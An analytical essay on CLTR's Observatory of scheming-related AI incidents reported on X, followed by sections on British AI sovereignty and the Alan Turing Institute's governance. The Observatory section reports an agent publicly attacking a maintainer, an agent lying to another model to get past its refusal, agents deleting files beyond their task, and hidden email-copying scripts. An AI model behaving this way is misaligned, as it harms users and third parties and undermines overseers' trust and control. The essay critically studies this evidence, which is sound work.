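### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

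CLTR uses "scheming" to mean a combination of misalignment, where an AI system acts against the intentions of its users or developers, and covertness, where it hides what it is doing. A "scheming-related incident" needs only one of the two, so an agent that openly deletes files its user wanted to keep would count. An incident also does not have to be a loss of control in the usual sense, since the user can often stop the agent and restore the files.

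| Step | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search finds posts that mention AI, contain an image or a link to a chat, and use a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm | 3,391,950 posts |
| Filtering | A cheap language model discards posts that clearly have nothing to do with scheming | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scores the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and posts with 5 or more qualify | 895 posts |
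| Removing duplicates | Software groups posts about the same event, and reviewers check the larger groups | 698 incidents |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but the filter also let through descriptions of bad behaviour. One purpose of the scoring was to reject posts that showed no record of a conversation.

Under the scoring instructions, Claude must exclude or mark down ordinary mistakes, jokes, adverts and cases where the user tricked the model into breaking its rules. If Claude is unsure between two scores, it must choose the lower. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is a better explanation than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post is not fully credible. A 9 requires unmistakable evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. Claude scores harm separately, on a scale from none to catastrophic,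 so a convincing post about a trivial incident can still get a low harm score.

Duplicates could easily have distorted the count, because 112 of the 895 posts concerned one agent that deleted a user's emails. The software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar. Reviewers inspected every group of three or more posts, but at least one of their decisions was questionable. They counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, although their notes describe one as a later report of a deletion already on the list and another as a follow-up. Two extra incidents barely change the total of 698, but nobody checked the smaller groups. The paper also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for "manual review", which leaves some doubt about how much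 of this checking people did.

To test the scoring, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts and measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Agreement between Claude and the experts' consensus was 0.77, the best result of nine models. The consensus was usually an average, which smooths out each expert's quirks and is easier to match, so the higher figure doesn't quite show that Claude is a better judge than the experts.

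With only 52 posts, the test is also too small to detect a low error rate, and even a low rate would matter here. Only about 1 in 200 of the posts that Claude scored qualified, so if it wrongly passed just 1 post in 400, about 460 of the 895 reports, or half, would be false. CLTR could easily estimate the share of false reports by having people score a random sample of the qualifying posts. Its review concentrated on the highest scores and on particular kinds of behaviour.

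### What the incidents were like

Almost three quarters of the incidents, 516 of the 698, received the lowest qualifying score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to a widely used software library. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

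In a clearer case of deception, a coding agent asked a second AI model to transcribe a video, and the second model refused. The agent then claimed the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and the second model produced it. Other incidents did more damage but looked less like scheming. One user asked an agent to clear a temporary store of files, and it wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs.

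Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and judged that most harm was minor or easy to repair. They also found no case of a model deliberately underperforming in a test or pretending to share its trainers' aims, two of the behaviours that most worry researchers. Posts from ordinary users are unlikely to reveal either, because both happen during testing or training.

### Why a 4.9-fold rise is not a rate

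The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. The researchers measure online discussion of scheming by the number of posts that passed the filter, which rose 1.7-fold between the same periods, from 31,159 to 53,449. Incidents per 1,000 filtered posts therefore rose about 2.9-fold, from about 2 to about 6.

This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' regression estimates that the daily count grew by about 47% a month, and their figures imply about 27% a month after adjusting for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI. But these results don't show why the count rose.

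The factor of 2.9 does not correct for growth in the number of AI agents in use. OpenClaw, a free framework for running a personal agent, appeared in November 2025, and the large developers released several models designed for agents before the study ended. The correction for the 1.7-fold rise in discussion may also be too large, because the incidents themselves may have caused part of that rise.

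Three things determine the Observatory's count: how many tasks people give to AI systems, how often the systems misbehave, and how often a user notices and posts the evidence. Suppose that the willingness to post grew 1.7-fold, in line with online discussion. The result then depends on how fast the use of agents grew, for which the figures below are only illustrations:

| Growth in tasks given to agents | Growth in willingness to post | Implied change in misbehaviour per task |
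|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7-fold | 2.9 times as frequent |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4 times as frequent |
| 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold | No change |
| 5-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.6 times as frequent |

Calculating a true rate of misbehaviour requires knowing how many tasks gave an AI system the chance to misbehave. That count should be broken down by model and type of task, because an agent that can delete files has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that only answers questions. AI companies hold most of this information. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot supply it, and that more agents, heavier use or changes in what people report could all explain the rise.

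### The summer of 2026

The Observatory was in the news again in August. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned digest, reports 306 incidents in July, 93.67% more than in June, and 1,664 in total by August. These figures imply 158 incidents in June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports the same rise in round numbers.

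CLTR also calculated a daily average for the 30 days to 7 August, which Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes. Daily averages for the other periods make the July increase look much less dramatic:

| Period | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

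People posted about as many incidents in July as in late winter. The count had fallen by roughly half in between and then recovered, and CLTR compared the increase to the surge in February. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, but it was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. If the use of agents grew by more than 8% between March and August, which seems very likely, people were posting fewer incidents per agent in use. Agents may have been behaving better, or users may just have become less likely to post about problems such as a deleted folder.

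Publicity, on the other hand, may have raised July's figure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, and someone who has just read about rogue agents is more likely to see their own agent's mistake as rebellion. To test this, CLTR would need to compare the July incidents with the number of posts that passed its filter, as it did in March.

### Who posts, and what the AI system intended

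The Observatory counts only incidents that someone has chosen to post about publicly on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Developers are among the people most likely to let an agent alter files, so this imbalance partly reflects where agents can do damage. But the Observatory will pick up few incidents from hospitals or councils, where staff may have to keep such failures confidential.

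Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that these gaps make the true number of incidents almost certainly higher than their count. They are probably right, since most people who lose a file to an AI agent don't post about it. But this doesn't show that the trend in their count is accurate, because the share of incidents that people report may have changed.

They also compare the Observatory to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but a cluster of them can reveal a real problem. The analogy is good for spotting new dangers but weaker for measuring them, because a medicines regulator can at least compare its reports with the number of prescriptions.

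Intent is harder to establish. An agent that wipes a drive may have misunderstood its instructions, and the researchers accept that poor comprehension could explain the most damaging incidents at least as well as scheming. Other cases rely on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Several include a confession the AI system made when its user confronted it, which is weak evidence because chatbots often agree with a user's accusations.

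The researchers answer that they told Claude to assume a mundane error when in doubt, and that error will become a less plausible explanation as models get better at following instructions. That instruction depends on a language model judging another model's motives from a screenshot. Backups and tighter permissions limit the damage from both clumsy and deceptive agents, but the distinction still matters in practice because only a deceptive agent will try to get round the people monitoring it.

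Some coverage ignored these doubts. SoylentNews' headline, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, did not mention that the increase was in reports of incidents. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, listed "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. The entry apparently mixed up users' posts with attacks that AI agents carried out during tests. CLTR is partly responsible for the confusion, because the paper's abstract describes an increase in "real-world incidents" and the other explanations appear only later.

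### Use as an early-warning system

The Observatory is most useful for showing that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. One well-documented case is enough to show this, even without knowing the total number of AI interactions. Shaffer Shane said in August, according to Eastern Eye, that people sometimes assume AI systems misbehave only in tests. The incidents are good evidence against that assumption, even if many turn out to be errors.

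It could also be fast, since software can find a post within minutes, whereas the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. If 20 users complained in one afternoon that the same model was forging their approval, AISI could call the developer, who could check its own records that day. The posts would justify the call but not an order to withdraw the model, because screenshots are easy to fake and a single software update might explain all the complaints.

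Many of the most serious incidents would never appear on X. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026, several weeks after the incident, that one of its agents had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. No member of the public could have posted about it sooner.

The method is also more likely to capture clumsy deception than skilled deception, because users can post only about deceptions they discover. If AI systems became better at hiding what they do, the count could fall even as the danger grew. CLTR hopes to see increasingly sophisticated concealment before users can no longer detect it, but that would require examining how the deceptions worked as well as counting them.

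## How much of its AI should Britain own?

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to secure and direct the AI it depends on. Most of the organisations that advise the British government want more of it, but they disagree about how much AI Britain has to own. The disagreement became practical on 12 June 2026, when the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. British customers lost access immediately.

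### Ownership, location and legal control

Whether an AI system is British depends on who owns it, where it is, and which government can give orders to the people who run it. More than one country can be involved, as with Britain's nuclear power stations. The French state owns EDF, which runs them, but the stations are in Britain and British regulators oversee them, so the French government could not easily turn them off.

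| Layer | Ownership | Location | Legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Private companies, some of them foreign | Mostly Britain | British regulators and planning law |
| Chips | Whoever buys them; American companies design most and Taiwanese factories make them | Britain, once installed | America can block new supplies through export controls |
| Data centres | Mostly foreign cloud companies | Britain or abroad | British law on British sites, but American law also binds American providers |
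| Models | Mainly American and Chinese developers | Wherever the servers are | The developer's government can stop access, except to copies that users already hold |
| Data | Hospitals, departments and companies | Often Britain | British law, though American authorities can make demands of American cloud companies |
| Applications | Software suppliers, or public bodies that build their own | Wherever the servers are | The contract, and the laws that bind the supplier |

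The exception concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A closed model stays on its developer's servers or those of a cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet.

Keeping data in Britain is the easiest kind of sovereignty to advertise, but it does less than people expect. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports the Open Rights Group's warning that American authorities can demand data that Microsoft or Amazon stores in Britain. TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* points out that a hospital could keep every patient record in a British data centre and still rely on software that only the supplier can operate. Its author runs Prem AI, a company with an interest in the subject, but the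 example is sound.

Chips are the hardest part of the AI supply chain to bring to Britain. In *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, thought Britain was unlikely ever to catch up across the whole chip industry. It wanted Britain to specialise in designing AI chips, a market it expected to grow by about 30% a year until 2030. That could earn Britain money and some bargaining power, but foreign factories would probably still have to make the most advanced chips.

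### Why TBI would leave frontier training to others

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (July 2025) explains that TBI would rather Britain used AI than developed it because the country lacks the money, land and energy to train frontier models. But spreading AI through hospitals, schools, defence and science would take more computing power than Britain has.

The two best-known figures in this debate measure different things. UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025) compared Britain's 3% of global computing power with America's 75%. The 3% is about 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity of all kinds, measured by the electricity it can draw, and much of it is poorly suited to AI. The 75% is the share of the world's AI supercomputers that America owns. Britain's share of those could be well below 3%. TBI blurred the figure further in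 January 2026 by writing that America "hosts" around 75% of AI computing capacity, since machines that an American company owns may be hosted elsewhere, such as in Slough.

TBI compared three strategies. A slow rollout would leave construction to industry and make Britain depend on other countries' data centres. A "shoot-for-the-moon" plan would cost more than £40 billion and provide 15 to 30 GW within five years, enough to train frontier models. That price looks low, because TBI also cites a forecast of trillion-dollar computing clusters that need up to 100 GW. That works out at $10 billion a gigawatt, so even 15 GW would cost $150 billion. TBI preferred "accelerated diversification", in which private investors would pay for most of about ten new AI data centres and Britain would reach 3 to 5 GW within a decade.

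According to TBI, 5 GW in 2030 would keep Britain at around 3% of the world's AI computing power, while failure could take it below 1%. But the forecasts TBI uses put world data-centre capacity in 2030 at 122 to just over 150 GW, so even if Britain built nothing more, its 1.8 GW would be 1.2% to 1.5% of the total. TBI's preferred range is below the government's target of 6 GW by 2030, although TBI wants energy planners to use the government's projections.

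Most of the reforms TBI proposed concern electricity, which accounts for 40% to 70% of a data centre's running costs. British industry pays about four times the American price for electricity, and a new site can wait a decade for a grid connection. The National Energy System Operator, which plans the electricity system, assumed in its 2030 plan that nobody would build data centres beyond those already in the pipeline in 2024. TBI wanted the operator to hire AI specialists, and wanted ministers to instruct it to prioritise data centres.

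New nuclear stations would eventually supply steady power. For the meantime, TBI suggested building data centres beside existing gas plants, which already have grid connections, and adding wind, solar or batteries on the same sites. It acknowledged that building many new gas power stations could keep Britain dependent on gas for decades, so it wanted agreements to turn the plants into back-up for the grid later.

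Under TBI's planning proposals, ministers would take over decisions about the most valuable projects, and councils would keep part of the business rates from data centres to give them a reason to accept new ones. The government would publish a list of public land suitable for building. TBI also wanted a central authority for AI Growth Zones, the areas the government chooses for new data centres, and planning decisions within eight months in those zones.

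These reforms address real obstacles, but they would mainly change where data centres are. Because the plan relies on private investment, it would probably increase foreign cloud companies' already large share of British compute. This is in tension with one of TBI's own arguments for building at home, that even trusted partners might put their own countries first in a shortage. The American owner of a data centre in Wales must still obey an American order, even if the data stays in Britain. The plan also suits Oracle, whose founder is a major funder of TBI.

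### Control, steer or depend

TBI dealt with control more directly six months later. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), Blair calls the urge to build everything at home understandable but wrong, because few countries could afford it and those that tried would fall behind. TBI defines sovereignty as agency and choice, and suggests that a government adopt one of three postures at each layer:

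- Control: the state owns or runs a system, or has enough legal authority over it that a foreign provider cannot withdraw it.
- Steer: the state influences a system that it doesn't own, through regulation, purchasing, partnerships and technical standards.
- Depend: the state relies on a foreign provider, preferably on terms that it has negotiated.

A country can depend on foreign AI actively or passively. Brazil runs joint AI laboratories with China, so its own researchers learn from the partnership. A country that takes a finished system it can't inspect or modify learns much less, and a long contract may make the arrangement hard to leave.

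Controlling a model would mean a British body keeping the weights on its own servers and employing people who could adapt the model. That would suit intelligence analysts, who cannot send secrets to a company abroad. The government might steer by buying only from suppliers that let AISI test their models and promise a year's notice before withdrawing one. A council depends on a model when its software sends every query to a server in America.

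Steering protects Britain against companies much better than against other states. A promise of a year's notice is useful if the supplier wants to drop an unprofitable product, but worthless if the supplier's government orders it to stop immediately.

TBI says that its framework sets out the options without recommending one. It insists only that critical services, such as health care and national security, have a fallback in case foreign access fails. But a government that took a single approach to the whole model layer would treat an intelligence database and a parking-permit chatbot alike. Ministers would do better to choose service by service, starting with those that must keep running.

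### The case for a British model

CETaS, the Turing's security centre, wants Britain to build more of its own AI. Its roadmap to 2030, published on 18 November 2026, calls for a pooled effort to produce a medium-sized British open-weight model, with a first build in late 2027. It also calls for fallback suppliers and a minister responsible for the programme.

Building a medium-sized model is a bet that size isn't all that matters. CETaS had already made this case in an April report. According to Horton's *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026), the report said that future breakthroughs would come from combining techniques and from specialised models, and were unlikely to come from scale alone. The Turing's head, George Williamson, made a similar argument in October, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*. He said Britain could not match the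 largest laboratories' money, but could own its intellectual property and offer smaller models to startups.

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) warns about self-sufficiency, but its paper *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a central UK Open-Source AI Lab, and its January report recommends smaller models that meet national needs. TBI and CETaS agree that Britain should not try to match the largest American models, but they differ over whether the country needs a general model of its own as insurance.

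One objection is that a British model would be no safer against withdrawal than an open-weight French or Chinese one, since anyone can download those today and their developers can't switch off the copies. But Britain would know what data went into its own model. This matters because a developer can hide behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and TBI lists such "sleeper agents" among the risks of foreign models. Britain would also have a team that could train the next version if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs. Williamson counts reliance on Chinese systems as a risk too, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

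Those benefits last only if the work continues. Kendall (2026), then technology secretary, said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. At that pace, a model left without updates for a year would fall three doublings behind. It might still write a good letter to a tenant, but it would be too weak to defend against an attacker using the newest model. The government would have to pay for new versions indefinitely, and it has often funded launches more readily than upkeep.

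A private company may build a British model before the government does. Cosine, a London startup, plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and have it ready by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026). Customers could run it on their own machines with no outside connection. BT, BAE Systems, NatWest and other companies have agreed to help design it, but the agreements do not commit them to buy it. "Frontier" is Cosine's own description of the model. If Lumen Sovereign can do the work that hospitals and banks need, ministers will have less reason to pay for a second British model.

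### Dependence through purchasing

Cambridge researchers working on the subject put more of the blame on how the state buys AI. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the university's AI programme, ai@cam, defines sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. This definition is more demanding than TBI's "agency and choice" because it includes the capacity to develop AI.

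ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* describes how dependence feeds itself. Suppose a council wants AI to help with planning applications. It chooses an established technology company, because that is the safe decision. A British startup with a rival product then lacks the large customer it needs to prove that the product works, and the next council has even less reason to choose it. Competition policy could help, but ministers hold back when they fear that it will scare off foreign investors. Public money ends up deepening the dependence that the government says it wants to reduce.

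This persuasively explains why British research so rarely leads to products sold by British companies, and the problem can be fixed without a new supercomputer. But if the startup gives early customers such as the council a worse product for the first two years, residents wait longer for their planning decisions. A successful startup may also sell itself to an American company, as DeepMind did to Google.

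Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) sees control of the infrastructure as the basis for a right to audit AI systems. AISI examines frontier models, but hospitals, councils and welfare offices already use hundreds of ordinary systems that officials can inspect only if the supplier agrees. Without the weights, training data and decision rules, officials can't check a benefits system for bias. A law or a standard contract could create the same right without a change of ownership. A single council could hardly impose such a contract on Microsoft, but central government could, because it buys for many public bodies at once.

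### What the government has built

The UK government's plans borrow from several of these positions. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 recommended what TBI describes as a mix of sovereign, domestic and international compute, and the government promised a 20-fold increase in public compute by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap*, published that July, includes the 6 GW target and describes its approach to sovereignty as "pragmatic, balanced and strategic".

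Sovereign AI, a £500 million unit with its own investment fund, opened in April 2026. It operates like a venture capital firm, and its first stake was in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes support of up to 1 million hours per startup on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI, and a visa decision within one working day for companies that receive investment.

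Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* reports a separate award of 160,000 GPU-hours that the government valued at £500,000, or about £3 an hour. At that price, the maximum allowance of a million GPU-hours is worth about £3 million. TBI put the cost of training some new models in 2025 at over $1 billion each, which is more than the unit's whole £500 million. The money can help a company that makes specialised software or a new kind of chip, but it isn't enough to produce a British rival to the leading American models.

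A stake doesn't give the state control either. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) said the fund had signed five deals giving it a right of first refusal when companies next raise money. That right helps the fund invest more, but it doesn't let the fund stop a foreign takeover. Ministers can already block the sale of sensitive AI companies under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, whether or not the state owns any shares.

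Kendall wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who now runs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, said in June that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The two aims can coexist, but Ilott's sounds much more like TBI's, and it describes more of what British public bodies do every day.

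Construction has been the weak point. When OpenAI dropped its British campus, it blamed obstacles that TBI had identified a year earlier. This is only moderate evidence that TBI was right, because a company that changes its mind has reason to blame the host country. The loss matters more for jobs and capacity than for control, since the campus would have run an American company's models.

Project SAIL, an industry taskforce, has proposed a more modest target of building data centres between 10 and 100 megawatts, which Britain could build quickly and which would suit hospitals and defence. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports the taskforce's finding that very few of the data-centre applications waiting for the grid are this size, and that about 93% of the 73 GW total falls into the two largest size bands. Executives from Microsoft, Cisco, BT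 and the data-centre company Nscale back the taskforce, and all four companies would gain from more construction. They have less to gain from its recommendation that public services relying on frontier models over the internet should have to keep an alternative, starting with health care.

### If America cuts off a model

The June order was a mild version of the event these plans are meant to prepare Britain for. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. The government cited a way of getting round Fable's safeguards as its reason for the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use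 of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Starmer's government asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). Washington then relaxed the controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The damage was limited because the models were only days old and Anthropic's earlier ones still worked. Software that automatically called the newest model could still have failed. The easiest protection, which does not require a plan for sovereignty, is a setting that lets a service switch to another model.

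A broader order would test the plans properly. Suppose that in 2028 America bars Britain from using any American model for six months but leaves American cloud services running. The judgement below is rough and assumes that each plan has gone well.

| Plan | Council letters | Hospital discharge summaries | Search for flaws in critical software | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBI | Probably stop | Continue on fallback compute | Much weaker | Standby capacity; private investors pay for most data centres |
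| CETaS | Continue on the British model or another supplier's | Continue | Weaker | Repeated training, second suppliers |
| Cambridge | Continue where a British supplier won the contract | The same | Much weaker | Higher prices or weaker products at first |
| Present policy | Depends on the council | Depends on the hospital | Much weaker | Little until the order comes |

Standby capacity is not very expensive. A thousand GPUs, enough to run 125 copies of a model that needs eight, would cost roughly £27 million a year at about £3 a GPU-hour. Making sure the fallback works is harder. A hospital would have to connect the second model to its records, check its summaries for mistakes and train staff to use it before the emergency.

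If the order also covered American cloud services, the results in the table would be much worse. The British model would also stop if it ran on Amazon's servers, even if those servers were in Britain. The only services to continue would be those on machines that a British organisation could run without American help, such as Isambard-AI or a hospital's own servers. In this case, the Cambridge emphasis on infrastructure is more useful than a new model, because Britain can download a model in advance but can't acquire a data centre quickly.

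TBI's strongest argument is that a public body that avoids the best model loses its benefits even when nothing goes wrong. If it avoided Fable for a year for fear of another 19-day interruption, it would go without the better model on the 346 days when it would have been available. For most office work, it makes more sense to use the best model available and keep a tested backup. Owning the system is worth the extra cost where even a short interruption is dangerous or where the data must stay secret.

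No plan protects the search for software flaws, which may be the AI service Britain would miss most. Before the order, Mythos 5 was available only to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. A medium-sized British model could do some of this work, but a hostile state with a better model would find flaws that the British one missed.

For that work Britain has to bargain for access. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords after the June order that the government aimed to build technologies "that no one else can do without". AISI is the best candidate so far, but its record is mixed. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.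 Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold access, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times' reporting. It adds that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

Someone also has to decide which services get a fallback and who pays. Narayan is the obvious choice for the responsible minister that CETaS wants, but he would again need other departments to cooperate. On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A committee under the prime minister could make those departments agree on a list of services and a budget.

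## Why did the Alan Turing Institute lose the confidence of its critics?

Critics say the Alan Turing Institute paid little attention to language models until ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague wanted to wind down its AI work. Others thought it was badly run or too close to a handful of universities. An independent panel that reviewed the institute for its main funder accepted some of these criticisms but still recommended five more years of public funding.

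### From data science to AI

George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the institute in the 2014 Budget, with £42 million over five years. It would specialise in data science, which uses statistics and computing to learn from large collections of data. EPSRC chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick as university partners from more than 20 applicants. The Turing opened in 2015 with its headquarters in the British Library, and BusinessCloud reports that eight more universities joined in 2018.

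In 2017 the government asked the Turing, a data science institute, to cover AI as well. Data science can be useful with a small team and a hospital's records, but research on the most advanced AI needs scarce experts and very large computers. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist involved since 2014, thinks the Turing should have had its own computing power. In *Ten Years of Turing* (2025), he describes the original set-up as "exclusive, and fragmented at same time".

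AI was one of several additions to the Turing's remit. The fullest case against the institute is *How not to build an AI Institute*, an essay by the technology writer Alex Chalmers that Alec Muffett reposted on his blog in 2025. Chalmers writes that ministers gave the Turing a part in funding financial technology before it had opened, and that a data ethics group followed a select committee's report in 2016. He relies heavily on anonymous insiders, one of whom told him that "there was never a superordinate goal".

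### Who paid, and what they wanted

The Turing's income came from several kinds of funder, and each had its own reasons for paying.

| Funder | Contribution | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC | Core grant, about £15 million a year by 2023 | A national institute, with its running costs covered |
| Universities | £1 million each from the five founders in 2017 | Research grants and prestige |
| Companies and foundations | Project money, such as £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation | Work on their own problems, from jet engines to fraud |
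| Defence and security bodies | Partnerships with GCHQ, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence | Research and advice on security |

Most of the academics who led the Turing's research kept their university jobs and often spent no more than two days a week at the institute, so their careers depended mainly on their universities. Some contributed a great deal, but one former staff member told Chalmers that others treated the institute as "a fancy coffee room".

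The universities also expected some of their money back. In 2019, according to Chalmers, the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer members paid £8 million and received less than £4 million. He calls the founders' gain a profit, which overstates it, because a university has to spend a grant on research. Some of the gap may reflect timing, since the newer members had joined only the year before. Even so, it is hard to defend a national institute giving its founders about four times as much as its newer members for each pound they paid in.

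The founders had more power as well as more money. Under the agreement that set up the Turing, every board member could veto a decision, and the board dealt with day-to-day matters as well as strategy. Ministers appointed neither the chair nor the chief executive, as Chalmers pointed out in UnHerd (2025), and could not direct the Turing's work even though they could call it the national AI institute.

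A chief executive who wanted to close 20 small projects in early 2022 and study language models instead would have faced several obstacles. Any board member could have blocked the plan in order to protect a project at their own university. Much of the income was tied to particular projects, so the chief executive could not have moved it. Rent and administration took part of the core grant, and EPSRC was then renewing that grant one year at a time, so a three-year programme would have been risky. Many of the researchers would have needed their universities' permission to change subject. It was much easier to start another project than to stop one, and the Turing ran several hundred in five years.

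### The funder's review

EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) was the Turing's first full five-year review, and Crowcroft says it came two years late. Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired a panel with six other outside members. Two of the six worked for the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, one was the transport department's chief scientific adviser, and none came from an AI company. EPSRC's Kedar Pandya both advised the panel and received its recommendations, so the panel was more independent of the Turing than of its funder, though it criticised both.

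The panel, which worked from May to December 2023, called the founding governance structure a "hindrance". The better-known phrase "not fit for purpose" comes from a Times Higher Education headline, *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). The panel objected mainly that the vetoes slowed decisions and gave the founding universities too much influence, although those universities no longer provided core funding. Some researchers elsewhere thought the Turing competed with them for grants and did work that a single university could have done.

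UKRI's auditors were less critical of the Turing's governance than the panel was. They found a good system with room for improvement, and gave it "moderate assurance". The two verdicts are compatible because the auditors mainly examined whether the Turing managed its risks and followed sound procedures, while the panel asked whether the right people held power.

The findings on money were worse. The panel could not work out from the Turing's documents how it had used the core grant, and received no financial plan for the next five years. A separate audit of research funding gave only "limited assurance", for three reasons:

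- Staff did not fill in timesheets consistently, so the auditors could not check whether salaries charged to a project matched the hours people had worked on it.
- The Turing had no method for calculating each project's share of overheads, and used a flat rate agreed with EPSRC.
- It recorded core spending when it paid a bill, rather than when it incurred the cost. EPSRC had earlier told it to do so.

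EPSRC was partly responsible for the last two problems. Neither audit summary reports any missing money, and the Turing's outside auditors had approved its 2022–23 accounts. But a funder still can't tell whether its grant was well spent if it can't trace the money.

Jennings and his colleagues still recommended five more years of funding, at £15 million a year or more. They had seen strong research and a good international reputation, and they trusted the incoming chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Doug Gurr. They also thought annual funding had caused some of the trouble by preventing long-term plans. They attached four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan to carry it out and a five-year financial plan. They warned UKRI not to use the Turing's founding model again anywhere without understanding the consequences.

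The government announced £100 million for the Turing in early 2024, shortly before EPSRC published the review. Over five years, that would come to £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum. Innes said the Turing had already rewritten its constitution to meet EPSRC's requirements. Chalmers wrote a year later that the five founders still had their vetoes and most of the board seats, which is hard to reconcile with her account.

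### Did the Turing miss language models?

Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". This is true of building language models, but a little unfair. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British AI company, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4 cost about $100 million (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). That is more than five years of the Turing's core grant, and no British university built a rival to GPT-4 either.

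Warning ministers that language models were coming would have taken almost no resources. Chalmers claims that the Turing's output did not mention these models until early 2023. That is a sweeping claim about several hundred projects, but other evidence is consistent with it. The Turing's 66-page strategy, published in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, mentions language models once by his count. At its annual conference that year, the only talk on generative AI was by Gary Marcus, an American critic of the technology.

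Chalmers blames British universities for this. Language models are built with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data. Many senior British computer scientists specialised in methods based on logic or probability, and doubted that deep learning would keep improving as the networks grew. The Turing drew its researchers from their departments, so it shared their doubts.

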